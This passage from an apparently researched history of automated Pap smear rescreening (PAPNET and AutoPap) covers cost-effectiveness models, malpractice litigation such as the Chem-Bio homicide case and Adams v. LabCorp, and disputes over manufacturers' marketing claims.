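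PAPNET changed diagnoses at about the same rate as the hospital's ordinary 10% recheck. At one finding per 150 slides, either method would have produced about 36 reports of ASCUS a year. Each report would have cost $2,850 with PAPNET and $333 by hand. PAPNET results took 13.9 days on average, compared with 3.9 for manual review. The study found no lesions in 1,200 slides, but with a sample that small, the true rate of lesions could still have been as high as one in 400. Brotzman and colleagues limited their conclusion to laboratories with few abnormal smears and good staff.

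### The price of a year of life

An abnormal report has no fixed value. One woman's ASCUS may come to nothing, while another woman's lesion would have killed her. Health economists therefore estimate how much longer women would live with a new test, and divide the extra cost by the extra life:

cost per year of life saved = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

Here *C*₁ and *L*₁ are the average lifetime cost and length of life with the new test, and *C*₀ and *L*₀ are the same quantities with the old one. Americans in the 1990s usually regarded anything under $50,000 as acceptable.

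Brown and Garber (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness of 3 methods to enhance the sensitivity of Papanicolaou testing*, estimated the costs and benefits of AutoPap, PAPNET and ThinPrep, a brand of liquid-based cytology. They took the improvement in sensitivity from eight published studies and simulated a group of women aged 20 to 65, who moved among nine health states at rates that changed with age. In the simulation, the new methods added between five hours and 1.6 days to the average woman's life and cost an extra $30 to $257 per woman, in 1996 dollars.

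These averages sound trivial because they spread a few large benefits over everyone. Among 10,000 women, 1.6 days each adds up to 44 years, which could mean one or two women living decades longer. Five hours each adds up to less than six years.

AutoPap had the lowest cost per year of life saved at every screening interval. That cost was $7,777 with screening every four years and $166,000, 21 times as much, with annual screening. PAPNET saved more years of life than AutoPap, but at a higher cost per year. All three methods looked more cost-effective where disease was more common or ordinary reading was less accurate.

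Two earlier models had produced more favorable results for PAPNET. Schechter (1996), in *COST-EFFECTIVENESS OF RESCREENING CONVENTIONALLY PREPARED CERVICAL SMEARS BY PAPNET TESTING*, adapted another researcher's model, built for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He assumed that ordinary screening missed 25% of low-grade and 15% of high-grade lesions, and that PAPNET raised sensitivity by 30%. This increase is possible if it means that PAPNET recovered 30% of the missed lesions, but not if it means 30% more detections, since for high-grade lesions 1.3 times 85% is more than 100%. Even recovering 30% of the missed lesions would have required PAPNET to catch nearly every detection error, since these are usually estimated to make up a third of all misses.

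Radensky and Mango (1998), in *Interactive neural network-assisted screening*, used a different model for women screened every three years from age 20 to 75. Laurie Mango was Neuromedical's chief medical officer. Most of their estimates were below $50,000, and the highest was $80,000. The estimates depended strongly on how good they assumed unaided screening to be.

| Model | Method | Screening interval | Cost per year of life saved |
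|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Garber | AutoPap | 4 years | $7,777 |
| Brown and Garber | AutoPap | 1 year | $166,000 |
| Schechter | PAPNET | 3 years | $25,185 |
| Schechter | PAPNET | 2 years | $48,474 |
| Radensky and Mango | PAPNET | 3 years | $35,000 to $80,000 |

All of these models relied on earlier studies for the assumption that the machines found more disease, and none tested it. In later trials where PAPNET replaced human screeners, it found about as many lesions as they did, which undermines the assumption for that use. If a method costs more and adds no years of life, it isn't cost-effective, however small the extra cost.

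### Why frequent screening made the machines worth less

A yearly smear gives a laboratory several chances to find a slow-growing lesion. If one smear has a probability *S* of revealing it, and the misses are independent, the chance that *n* smears in a row all miss it is (1 − *S*)ⁿ. Raising the sensitivity to *S*′ therefore helps a share of women equal to

(1 − *S*)ⁿ − (1 − *S*′)ⁿ

Suppose 1,000 women have lesions that will become cancer after six years, and a smear catches half of them each time. Perfect rereading would eliminate the third of misses that are detection errors, raising sensitivity from 50% to 67%.

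| Screening interval | Smears in six years | Lesions always missed, ordinary reading | Lesions always missed, perfect rereading | Women helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 250 | 111 | 139 |
| 2 years | 3 | 125 | 37 | 88 |
| 1 year | 6 | 16 | 1 | 14 |

Annual screening also means paying to reread three times as many slides as screening every three years, and the number of women helped per slide falls about thirtyfold.

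The example exaggerates, because misses are not really independent. A lesion that sheds few cells may escape several smears in a row, and some cancers grow too fast for the next smear to catch them in time. Judith Petterson, a nurse practitioner in Reno who offered PAPNET to all her patients, worried about a woman who gets two false normal reports and then skips the next year's smear because she thinks she is safe.

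A fuller model also shows that computer rescreening can prevent fewer deaths when women are screened more often, though the decline is less steep. In this model, summarized by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), 1,001 women in a group would die of cervical cancer without screening. Ordinary smears every three years reduced the deaths to 189, smears every two years to 116, and annual smears to 40. A machine that prevented every remaining death could save at most 189 women under three-yearly screening and 40 under annual screening. Because annual screening uses three times as many slides, the machine's maximum benefit per slide is 14 times lower than under three-yearly screening.

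The same reasoning explains the most useful result in Brown and Garber, that any of the three new methods, used every three years, saved more life at lower cost than an ordinary smear every two years. In the six-year example, perfect rereading every three years takes a third fewer smears than ordinary screening every two years and misses 111 lesions instead of 125. Leaving aside follow-up costs, switching to the three-year schedule with a $40 recheck saves money only if the smear and the visit together cost more than $80. With a $10 recheck, they need to cost more than $20.

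But few American doctors offered women a better test in exchange for fewer visits. Some medical organizations recommended a smear every year, and PAPNET was added to that. McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999), in *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, observed that agencies kept recommending annual smears although models consistently showed that moving from a smear every two or three years to one every year was extremely expensive. They suggested that an annual appointment might be easier to remember or might bring women in for other tests. It might also put off women who dreaded the examination.

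### The Duke report

McCrory and his co-authors had reviewed the new devices at Duke University for AHCPR, the federal health research agency. Their review found that only three of 84 studies of the ordinary smear were well protected from bias. Its best estimate of the smear's sensitivity was 51%, with a confidence interval of 37% to 66%, much lower than most earlier cost models had assumed. Radensky and Mango, for example, used 85% in their main analysis. The lower sensitivity gives a rereading machine more to find only if the extra misses are detection errors.

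There was little evidence on the devices themselves. The search found 939 references, but only one study of PAPNET and none of AutoPap met the original standard, which required colposcopy or biopsy and enough data to calculate both sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers then accepted studies that relied on expert rereading, which gave them 11 on PAPNET and six on AutoPap. These studies showed better sensitivity but did not establish the effect on false alarms.

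AHRQ's summary *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* describes the cost model. The model followed women from age 15 to 85 in yearly steps through 20 states of health, and compared ordinary smears, liquid-based cytology and complete computer rescreening at intervals of one, two and three years. It discounted future costs and benefits by 3% a year, which matters for a test whose benefits come so late. A year of life gained 20 years in the future counted as a little over half a year.

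Ordinary screening every three years cost about $4,100 per year of life saved, compared with no screening. Nuovo and colleagues reported that adding new technology at the same interval cost $22,010 for each additional year of life saved, still below $50,000. That figure was for a method that improved the first reading, removed 60% of false negatives and added $10 to the cost of a slide. With more frequent screening, the cost rose above $50,000.

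The favorable case for rescreening machines also assumed that they cost $10 a slide and removed at least 85% of false negatives. PAPNET's price was two to five times higher, and by the report's own estimate of sampling error, rereading could remove at most a third of false negatives.

AHCPR (1999) announced in its press release that the new technologies were more cost-effective than the traditional test at screening intervals of three years or more. The model's figures do not support this. A dollar spent on giving unscreened women an ordinary smear every three years gained about five times as much life as a dollar spent on improving the test. The researchers were more careful, and thought the estimates too imprecise to rank the new methods against one another.

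#### What happened after an abnormal report

The price of a slide was only part of the cost. *Setting the target for a better cervical screening test* (2000), a follow-up analysis, varied the extra price of a more sensitive test from $15 down to nothing. Total spending rose even when the better test cost no more than the old one, because a more sensitive test finds more of the common low-grade lesions, which doctors then have to evaluate and sometimes treat. More false alarms raised spending further, especially with frequent screening. The analysis concluded that efficient screening needs a test that is better at finding the lesions most likely to become cancer. Most of the extra lesions PAPNET found were less likely to do so.

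Manual rescreening was not necessarily cost-effective either. Raab (1999), in *Cost effectiveness of rescreening cervicovaginal smears*, used follow-up data on 16,188 rescreened smears. Rescreening revealed high-grade disease in 0.40% of women with a history of cervical disease, but in only 0.04% of women without one. For the second group, rescreening 15% of smears instead of none cost $386,890 per year of life gained. By the $50,000 standard, a laboratory should have concentrated on women with a history and rescreened few of the others. But the law required it to reread a tenth of normal slides regardless, so PAPNET's defenders could fairly say that critics were judging the machine by a standard that existing practice also failed to meet.

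### The women who had no smear

O'Leary's main objection was that the money could do more good elsewhere. Half of the American women who developed cervical cancer had never had a smear, so no method of rereading slides could help them. He and his colleagues wrote in their paper that reaching more women was "likely to be much more cost-effective" than computer rescreening (quoted in *Studies show mixed results for Papnet*, 1998). O'Leary told reporters that even one smear every three years could prevent up to 90% of invasive cancers.

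He also said that 80% of cervical cancers occurred in women who had gone five years without a smear. The Los Angeles Times gave the same percentage for deaths, and Nuovo and colleagues reproduced an estimate of about 60% of cases. The argument holds on any of these figures. In the model with 1,001 deaths, screening previously unscreened women every three years prevents 812 deaths, while a perfect test for women already screened every three years could prevent at most 189. On average, each newly screened woman benefits at least four times as much as a woman who gets a better test.

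The hospital that would have spent $102,600 on PAPNET could have bought between 2,000 and 5,000 smears at the $20 to $50 that patients typically paid in 1990, not counting the cost of finding the women and persuading them to come. These women were often uninsured, and those least likely to have had a recent smear were over 50, the age group at highest risk. McCrory and colleagues agreed that wider screening would probably reduce deaths more than a better test would, but they had not studied programs to widen it. No one in this debate had worked out what such a program would cost per year of life saved.

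It was also unclear who would redirect the money. If a woman declined a $40 recheck, she kept the money, and no clinic received it. The argument for spending the money elsewhere was much stronger against a public program or insurer that proposed to pay for PAPNET for everyone, because it could divide its budget differently. The argument was also stronger if the new methods raised the price of every smear. Nuovo and colleagues warned that higher costs could keep away women who already had trouble getting care.

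### Whether patients should decide

Neuromedical argued that the choice belonged to patients. Panagy compared PAPNET to mammograms, which women had also once hesitated to pay for, and said "you can't put a dollar value on the life years gained." The company's chief medical officer published an estimate of that value the same year. Brian Levitt, the first doctor in Georgia to use PAPNET, gave each patient a form to accept or refuse it, and said most were willing to pay the $49. Almost all his patients with breast cancer accepted, because they wanted peace of mind.

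A woman who understood the odds might reasonably have paid $49 for the recheck, but the odds were hard to learn. The company advertised that PAPNET increased detection by up to 30%. If 4% of smears are abnormal, that would mean a new abnormal report for about one woman in 80. In the Air Force study, it was one in 913. Even Levitt, an enthusiast, got some details wrong, saying that the machine selected the 25 most abnormal cells when it actually displayed 128 pictures.

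Mango made the best case for paying. She said PAPNET was most valuable where a laboratory did rushed or sloppy work, and managed-care plans often chose the cheapest laboratory with the fastest results. The variation in yield between laboratories supports this. But she also pointed out that patients and doctors usually couldn't judge a laboratory's quality, so they couldn't tell whether a recheck at theirs was worth $40. A woman whose recheck came back as ASCUS might also need another smear or a colposcopy, which she or her insurer would have to pay for.

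## How did malpractice law affect the use of the machines?

Stained slides last for years, so when a woman developed cervical cancer, her lawyer could ask the laboratory for her old smears and hire an expert to reread them. Few other medical examinations leave such complete evidence, so laboratories had good reason to think about lawsuits when they considered a machine that reread slides.

To win, the woman had to show that the laboratory fell below the standard of care, that its error delayed her diagnosis, and that the delay harmed her. Greenberg explains in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices* that American courts generally judge a doctor against either a "reasonable physician" or the custom of the profession. For a smear, the question is whether a competent reader would have caught the abnormal cells. Missing a lesion is not automatically negligent, because competent readers also miss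 some.

*Pap test perils* (Gatter, 2003) describes one appellate case under invented names. A laboratory reported that all six of "Ms. Kelsy's" smears from 1977 to 1986 were negative. In 1987, when she was 34, doctors found advanced cancer and gave her a 20% to 25% chance of surviving five years. She died the next year. University pathologists who knew the biopsy result reread the three surviving slides. They called the 1986 and 1987 smears malignant and found precancerous changes in the one from 1984.

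The laboratory argued that the deadline for suing over the 1984 slide had passed. The court still let the jury consider the slide, because it regarded years of routine smears as a continuing relationship on which the patient relied. This made the case worth much more, since her lawyers argued that a correct report in 1984 would have given her at least a 90% chance of survival. The jury also heard that a coworker had called the cytotechnologist sloppy and hurried. The laboratory's two cytotechnologists read about 18,000 smears a year, or 9,000 each if they shared the work equally. That was well under the 12,000 that Koss recommended, so a reasonable workload did not protect the laboratory.

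Most women have many smears, and each one could be misread. A reader who catches 90% of abnormal slides has a 27% chance of missing at least one of three abnormal slides.

By the mid-1990s, misread smears accounted for most of what insurers paid for pathologists' errors. According to Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk*, an article for hospital risk managers, Pap smears made up a third of malpractice cases in anatomic pathology (diagnosis from tissue and cells) in 1994, but 77% of paid losses. The average Pap smear case therefore cost nearly seven times as much as the average other case. In 1995, pathologists' average payment on a Pap smear claim was $116,560, the highest for any type of pathology claim. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists (1999) told Congress that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, paid $7.15 a smear. At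 that rate, one average payment equaled the fees for about 16,300 smears.

### The five-year review

Federal rules unintentionally helped plaintiffs. When a laboratory found a high-grade lesion or cancer, it had to reread any of the woman's normal smears from the previous five years that it still had. If the new reading would change her care, the laboratory had to send her doctor an amended report. Regulators wanted laboratories to learn from their mistakes, but Relias Media compared handing over an amended report to "inviting a lawsuit."

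The pathologist Marshall Austin told Paxton (2015) that litigation "really went up dramatically" after the government issued these rules in 1992. Barbara Crothers, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), said that in some cases as many as 50% to 90% of the old slides turned out to be atypical in some way. She said this was partly because a reviewer who knows that a woman has a lesion will search the whole slide for anything suspicious. In Rhode Island, the state health department ordered a hospital to rescreen a series of slides and amend its reports. Patients, including some women who did not have cervical cancer, filed 15 lawsuits.

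Gatter, a pathologist and lawyer, advised laboratories to record that they had done the review but to leave out the new diagnosis unless the rules required it. "No good comes of recording the new diagnosis," he wrote, because it strengthens the case against the laboratory without helping the patient. A record of the diagnosis might not improve her treatment, but she could learn from it that someone had probably made a mistake, which she would need to know to seek compensation.

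### Homicide charges in Milwaukee

In April 1995, Milwaukee County's district attorney, E. Michael McCann, charged a laboratory with reckless homicide over misread Pap smears. He believed it was the first such prosecution.

Karin Smith and Dolores Geary belonged to the same health maintenance organization, which sent their smears to Chem-Bio Corporation of Oak Creek, Wisconsin, where the same technician read them. Carlson reported in *Murder Charges Urged In Fatal Misdiagnosis* that an expert at the inquest found obvious signs of cancer on Geary's 1987 smear and called the cancer on Smith's 1988 and 1989 slides "unequivocal." Doctors did not diagnose either woman's cancer until 1991. Geary died in 1993 at 40. Smith asked McCann to investigate before she died in March 1995 at 29.

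McCann told the inquest jury that Chem-Bio paid by the slide and ran no random checks, and that the technician read 20,000 to 40,000 smears a year, which is 83 to 167 a day over 240 working days. The company's lawyer objected that the inquest was biased because the district attorney had chosen the witnesses. The American Medical Association's general counsel questioned the use of criminal law where nobody had willfully done wrong, and said that licensing boards existed to deal with bad practice.

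Chem-Bio pleaded no contest on December 4, 1995, to avoid a trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Accused of Homicide in Pap Smear Case Pleads No Contest* (1995) reported that the company planned to appeal, arguing that the charges came too late. The agreement also let it contest whether a corporation can be charged with homicide. The technician and the doctor who oversaw the laboratory avoided charges by accepting six years of conditions on their professional conduct, without admitting a crime. The judge later fined the company $20,000, the maximum, and called the sum "absolutely inadequate," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Lab Which Misread Pap Smears Fined*. The two families had already settled their civil suits for a total of $9.8 million.

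Judging by the inquest evidence, almost any second reader should have recognized the cancer on Smith's two slides. But the standard recheck of a random 10% of slides would have had only a 19% chance of including either one. A laboratory as bad as Chem-Bio needed a person or a machine to recheck every slide.

### A protection and a risk

PAPNET's sellers marketed it as legal protection. NetMed told its investors that better detection could reduce the "possibility of malpractice litigation for the patient's doctor and laboratory." A laboratory that caught its own error before issuing the report would have no injured patient to compensate. If the second check also missed the lesion, the laboratory could still show a jury that it had done more than the law required.

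A recheck could also increase a laboratory's legal risk. Neil Rosen, a Pittsburgh lawyer who had dealt with false-negative cases, told Relias Media that a laboratory that chose to use the machine took on an obligation to use it correctly, although he thought the added risk was slight. If a laboratory kept PAPNET's tape of pictures, a lawyer might be able to show the jury the cell that a reviewer had seen and dismissed. ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, warned in 1998 that losing or damaging a slide while shipping it to the scanning center could also increase a laboratory's liability.

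A wider worry was that the machines would change what courts expected of every laboratory. Where courts judge negligence by custom, a laboratory can defend itself by showing that it did what other laboratories did. For a laboratory without the machine, this defense weakens as more of the others buy it. By NeoPath's count, six laboratories did nearly half of all American screening, so custom could change quickly. In Vivo's *Smear Campaign* (1996) predicted that if one of the three national laboratories committed to AutoPap, its competitors would probably have to follow, "if not for scientific reasons then to reduce liability exposure."

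Jack Bierig, CAP's general counsel, told Relias Media that PAPNET had definitely not become the standard of care, and that neither the existence of a new technology nor research showing that it caught some false negatives created a duty to use it. Bierig represented pathologists, whom such a duty would have exposed to lawsuits, but Rosen and the gynecologists' professional association agreed with him. Oncology NEWS International wrote in November 1998 that the standard might shift as automated screening spread, but that a patient was unlikely to win just because her doctor had failed to recommend it.

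#### Whom to tell

It was less clear whether anyone had a duty to tell women that the machines existed. ECRI, quoted in *Studies show mixed results for Papnet*, described a dilemma for pathologists. A pathologist who told referring doctors about automated screening might reduce his own liability, because the decision would then be theirs. But the doctors, on whom he depended for work, might worry that they could now be sued for not telling their patients, and blame him. ECRI thought it unclear whether doctors had any duty to pass the information on, and said some lawyers doubted that hearing about it from a pathologist would change the doctors' legal exposure.

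Oncology News International's *Reducing Malpractice Risk From False-Negative Pap Smear Tests* advised doctors to tell every patient about automated screening, including its drawbacks and cost, and to document what they had said. A patient who refused it would find it very hard to argue negligence if her smear result proved wrong. Bierig also thought that recording her decision would greatly reduce the doctor's liability. Because a signed refusal cost nothing and protected the doctor at least as well as the test did, the law gave doctors much more reason to mention PAPNET than to care whether patients used it.

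### Did the fear of lawsuits sell machines?

Officials at the West Florida Medical Center Clinic in Pensacola considered PAPNET in August 1997. Luci Bailly, the clinic's director of quality and risk management, told Relias Media that she had at first thought it might be a good way to reduce liability. But the clinic's pathologists did not think it solved the problem of false negatives, and Bailly thought they would have been "pushing for it" if it were as good as it could be. The clinic decided that the test was not worth about $40 a patient, which insurers were unlikely to pay. It chose to concentrate on getting women to come in every year and on following up abnormal results.

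A rough calculation supports that decision. By the earlier estimate, perfect rereading could have helped about 1,260 American women a year who developed cervical cancer. If all of them had sued and received the average $116,560, the total would have been $147 million, or about $3 for each of the 48 million smears reported as normal. That would have paid for a manual recheck, but not for AutoPap at $8 to $12 or PAPNET at $30 to $50. The pathologist Richard DeMay told Oncology News International that a judgment could cost as much as $750,000. If every woman had received that much, the total would have been about $20 a slide, enough for AutoPap but not for PAPNET. The calculation understates the possible savings by leaving out legal fees, bad publicity and payments by other defendants, but overstates them by assuming that the machine never misses an abnormal smear and that every injured woman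 sues and wins.

A laboratory might still have paid more than the average to avoid a disaster like Chem-Bio's, or passed the price on to patients. But there is little evidence that liability changed what laboratories bought, and it is mostly predictions by sellers, lawyers and trade journalists. In Vivo found that laboratory directors wanted to reduce their exposure but doubted that the machines would improve screening enough to justify the cost. Some also feared legal trouble from offering a service that poor women couldn't afford. When Blue Shield, a health insurer, agreed to pay for PAPNET, *Blue Shield reimburses for automated Pap smears* suggested that this might make the test more cost-effective in reducing malpractice cases, but that was also a prediction. When SmithKline Beecham's laboratories and the health plan Kaiser Permanente chose AutoPap in 1998, The Dark Report's *Kaiser,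 SBCL To Automate Pap Smear Screening* (1998) gave quality and productivity as the reasons. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to such decisions without being mentioned in announcements. It led the Pensacola clinic to consider a machine, but the clinic didn't buy one.

### The zero-error argument

Many pathologists thought the courts needed reform more than the Pap smear did. "Litigation is killing the Pap test," DeMay told Oncology News International. He argued that even the best laboratories miss 5% to 10% of abnormal smears, and that a realistic standard would be a miss rate below 15% to 20%. A court that treats each miss as negligence, regardless of the laboratory's overall record, in effect requires laboratories to make no errors. DeMay wanted legislation to prevent this. He feared that damages, regulation and new technology would together raise the price of a Pap smear to $100, so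 that fewer women could afford one and more would develop cancer.

Pathologists felt exposed to malpractice suits because a jury would see only a miss that had ended badly, and not the many thousands of slides that the same laboratory had read correctly. Such misses were probably a small fraction of the total. American laboratories reported about 2 million abnormal smears a year. If they missed another 5% to 10% of all abnormal slides, they made roughly 105,000 to 220,000 misses a year, compared with about 1,260 cancers that better reading might have prevented.

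The law did not formally require perfection. Rosen said that he wanted to know why a report was wrong, and that a laboratory that had met the standard of care might not be liable. Pathologists were complaining about how juries applied this standard when a young woman was dying. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists told Congress that the legal system demanded a "zero error rate," and put the smear's irreducible false negative rate at 10% to 40%. That range includes sampling errors, which the reader of the slide could not have prevented, so it is a poor guide to how often a laboratory should be excused.

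DeMay's proposal would also be unfair to some patients. If courts looked only at a laboratory's average, a woman whose slide was covered with cancer cells might get nothing because the laboratory had read other women's slides well. DeMay accepted that patients must be able to sue, and the Milwaukee case strongly supports this. The criminal court could fine Chem-Bio only $20,000, and a licensing board could have stopped people from practicing but couldn't have compensated the families.

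### Reading the slide without knowing the ending

In practice, it was hard to tell an excusable miss from a negligent one. Skoumal and Maygarden pointed out in *Malpractice in Gynecologic Cytology* (1997) that the plaintiff's expert often searched one woman's slides selectively, in retrospect, while the original reader had been doing routine screening. They called for guidelines for expert witnesses, which the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology produced in 1998.

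The guidelines recommended a blinded review, in which several reviewers read the disputed slide along with other normal and abnormal slides, without knowing which one led to the lawsuit. Under the guidelines, a laboratory has breached its duty only if the reviewers consistently find a significant abnormality that it missed. Bierig, who helped write the guidelines, compared this method to a police lineup.

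Much depends on what "consistently" means. Suppose three reviewers read independently:

| Share of competent readers who would catch the lesion | Chance that all three catch it | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% |

If all three readers have to agree, a woman loses her case about half the time even when four out of five competent readers would have caught her lesion. An expert who knows she has cancer might find the lesion in every row of the table, including the one where half of competent readers would have missed it.

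In the 1997 PAPNET study by Koss and colleagues, reviewers reclassified 20% of old smears that had been read as normal, from women with high-grade lesions or cancer. Crothers said some five-year reviews found rates of 50% to 90%. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, but the reviewers may also have had different standards for an atypical cell, and Crothers was describing the highest rates.

Pap smear claims fell after 1998. The Doctors Company, the country's largest insurer of physicians, averaged 19.7 a year from 1995 to 1997, 7 from 1998 to 2003, and 1.4 from 2004 to 2010. Austin told Paxton that the guidelines might not have caused the drop. Liquid-based cytology and HPV testing were also spreading, and Crothers thought that new technology and better slide preparation were the main reasons for the calmer legal climate. PAPNET can't have contributed much, since its maker went bankrupt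 in 1999. The remaining claims were expensive, averaging $596,455 from 1999 to 2010.

#### Adams v. LabCorp

Christina Adams had five Pap smears between January 2006 and September 2008. Laboratory Corporation of America (LabCorp), one of the national laboratories, read them all. In August 2009 doctors found that she had cervical cancer, which had spread to her lymph nodes. Her expert witness was Dorothy Rosenthal, by then at Johns Hopkins, who in 1990 had described laboratories' eagerness for machines that weren't ready. Rosenthal knew the diagnosis and spent about 90 minutes on Adams's slides. She judged LabCorp's readers by what she would expect of a cytotechnologist the day after graduation, and concluded that they had fallen below that standard.

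Ninety minutes for five smears averages 18 minutes per smear, although Paxton counts only four slides. Crothers said routine screening takes ten minutes at most and suggested that the cells might have been hard to find, though she acknowledged that photography might account for some of the ninety minutes.

In 2012 a federal trial judge excluded Rosenthal's testimony, largely because she had not done a blinded review, and ruled for LabCorp. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014) and sent the case back. The judges called the guidelines requiring blinded review "policy proposals" by people with an interest in making themselves harder to sue. They noted that the guidelines imposed this requirement only on the side alleging negligence, and that LabCorp's own expert had not done a blinded review either. They also found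 that the guidelines cited no empirical evidence that knowing the outcome "inevitably biases" a reviewer. The judges reasoned that jurors already know that "hindsight is 20/20" and could weigh the risk of bias themselves.

The court was right that the guidelines were one-sided, but its confidence in jurors is harder to justify. A juror may know about hindsight bias and still be unable to tell how hard a cell was to find, especially from a photograph with the cell already marked. The ruling left either side free to use a blinded review. The law professor David Bernstein criticized the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A regrettable Eleventh Circuit expert testimony ruling*, and Schachtman Law's *The Eleventh Circuit Confuses Adversarial and Methodological Bias, Manifestly Erroneously* accused the judges of neglecting the federal rule that expert methods must be reliable.

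Bierig said the guidelines should apply equally to experts on both sides, which he thought had been the intention, and should explain their reasoning. CAP's cytopathology committee reviewed them in December 2014 and recommended only minor edits.

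## Who supported the machines, who resisted them, and why?

In February 1996, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) complained to the FDA about how Neuromedical Systems was promoting PAPNET. In 1998, the gynecologists' professional association declined to recommend the machine. But some of the best-known people in the field supported PAPNET, and at least one laboratory that stopped using it later used AutoPap.

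### Koss, Rosenthal and the Leiden laboratory

Leopold Koss argued in 1989 that many laboratories were overworking their screeners, and he began testing PAPNET the next year. "I wouldn't be wasting my time if the instrument were not promising," he told the Los Angeles Times. Dorothy Rosenthal, whose department at UCLA planned to install one within weeks, said she had "a cupboard full of cases of women who were diligent" about having smears and died anyway. She published her own study of PAPNET on missed smears in 1996 and co-wrote another with Koss and nine others in 1997. Before they took up the machine, both had concluded that screeners missed too much.

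The laboratories that Rosenthal described as ready to order five machines at once had been offered something cheaper and more convenient than the service that finally went on sale. In 1990 Neuromedical expected to place machines in laboratories and charge $5 a smear. By 1996 it was scanning the slides at its own centers, and patients were paying about $35.

Mathilde Boon and Lambrecht Kok, in Leiden in the Netherlands, used PAPNET for routine screening. Kok, Boon and colleagues (2001), in *Less medical intervention after sharp demarcation of Grade 1‐2 cervical intraepithelial neoplasia*, dated the daily use of neural networks on Dutch smears to 1992 and drew on the records of 133,196 women. Routine use began three years before the FDA first approved PAPNET. It had apparently lasted about nine years when the paper appeared, two years after PAPNET's manufacturer went bankrupt.

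Boon and Kok also co-wrote *Neural network-based screening (NNS) in cervical cytology* (2001), a study of whether laboratories needed the microscope at all. In hybrid screening, the usual method, the reader went back to the slide for some cases. In pure screening, the reader made the diagnosis from the pictures alone. The study tried pure screening on 985 cases, of which 192 came from women with cancer or a precancerous lesion. It is easier for a reader to stay alert when about one case in five involves disease than when one smear in 25 is abnormal, the usual American rate.

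Boon had earlier reported higher detection rates with PAPNET in a large series, but Farnsworth and colleagues pointed out that each smear had been read by only one method. Unless the smears were assigned to the methods at random, the women in the two groups may have differed.

#### Ties to the manufacturers

Neuromedical Systems paid some of its supporters. Its *Prospectus Supplement No. 6* (1997) disclosed consulting agreements with prominent people in cytology, pathology and gynecologic oncology. One was Arthur Herbst, chairman of obstetrics and gynecology at the University of Chicago, who received about $83,500 plus expenses from 1994 to 1996 and joined the board in June 1996. The filing's general description of these agreements doesn't show that Koss, Rosenthal or Boon had one.

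The ties behind the studies are easier to trace:

| Study | Tie to a manufacturer | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Koss and colleagues, 1997 | Almost certainly the main study in Neuromedical's FDA application | PAPNET revealed missed lesions on old smears |
| Radensky and Mango, 1998 | Mango was Neuromedical's chief medical officer | PAPNET usually cost less than $50,000 per year of life saved |
| Sherman and colleagues, Costa Rica, 1998 | Industry sponsorship | PAPNET gave fewer false alarms but no gain in sensitivity |
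| Patten and colleagues, 1997 | Patten worked for NeoPath | AutoPap beat a random recheck |
| Farnsworth and colleagues, 1996 | None, by the authors' declaration | A PAPNET recheck added 7% to abnormal reports |
| PRISMATIC, 1999 | None known; Britain's health service sponsored it | PAPNET gave fewer false alarms but no gain in sensitivity |

The Costa Rican study had a tie to the company, yet its results were unflattering. Farnsworth and colleagues were independent and thought their 7% increase worthwhile, although the company was advertising up to 30%. Company money probably had more influence on which studies people did than on their results. Neuromedical needed evidence that PAPNET found missed lesions, and old smears could supply it quickly. The company had less reason to pay for a comparison between PAPNET and a second human reader.

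### The appeal to patients

Neuromedical claimed in 1990 that, in its own tests, PAPNET had never missed a smear with cancerous cells. The claim did not cover women whose abnormal cells never reached the slide, and independent studies were still years away.

By June 1996 the company had begun a campaign to reach 30,000 gynecologists and other physicians, and planned to advertise directly to women later that year. Rutenberg told In Vivo that women would pay the $35 themselves for a more accurate result. Their payments would protect the company if insurers refused to cover the test, but sales would then depend on how much women worried that their last normal report was wrong.

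Neuromedical had some justification for going directly to patients. Women's groups had been doing so for twenty years, as *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job* (Casper and Clarke, 1998) describes. In the mid-1970s the Coalition for the Medical Rights of Women took up the problem of a San Francisco laboratory's high error rate, found that such errors were widespread, and published a guide called "Choosing a Pap Smear Lab." Public anger had also helped produce the 1988 law on laboratories. Professional bodies had known about missed smears for years without stopping the worst offenders, so a company could fairly say that patients needed to hear about missed smears. But unlike the coalition, which advised women on how to judge a laboratory, Neuromedical was selling them a test.

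#### Free tests for poor women

In October 1996 the University of Florida (1996) announced that Neuromedical would give thousands of poor women free PAPNET tests at ten academic health centers over two years. Shahla Masood, a pathologist at the university's Jacksonville campus, had proposed the idea to the company and became the program's medical director. She planned to use the results to judge whether PAPNET helped these women. If it did, she would press insurers and the government to make it available to everyone.

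Laurie Mango argued that an accurate reading mattered more for poor women because several years might pass before their next smear. This fits the cost models, in which a recheck does the most good where screening is infrequent. The program also countered the objection that only women with money could buy the test, though it could help only women who had a smear at a clinic. It helped Neuromedical too, by introducing PAPNET to ten teaching hospitals, and it could produce evidence for insurers.

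#### Complaints about the claims

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) told the FDA that Neuromedical's promotional claims were misleading and inaccurate. It was especially concerned that the company was exaggerating the problem of false negatives to scare women into asking for PAPNET, and that women who lost confidence in the smear might stop having it. Masood hoped instead that a more accurate test would encourage women to come more regularly.

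Rutenberg's figures give CAP's complaint some support. He told In Vivo that in nationwide trials PAPNET had found abnormalities in 4.8% of smears presumed negative. At that rate, the country's 48 million normal reports would yield 2.3 million more abnormal smears a year, more than doubling the total number of abnormal smears. His other claim, an increase of up to 30%, implies at most 600,000 more. Both could be true only if the trial smears were far from typical. The corresponding rate in Sydney was 0.5%.

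On February 9, 1996, according to The Gray Sheet, NeoPath retracted statements from the previous September about the relative sensitivity of its AutoPap and Neuromedical's PAPNET, after the FDA objected that they were unfair. Neuromedical was saying that AutoPap would improve detection by only 2% to 4%. Alan Nelson of NeoPath called this a misrepresentation of the data and complained that such claims had at one point made his company's stock fall. In July Neuromedical sued NeoPath, alleging false advertising and unfair competition, among other things, according to a later Gray Sheet item, *In Brief NeoPath v Neuromedical Systems Inc*.

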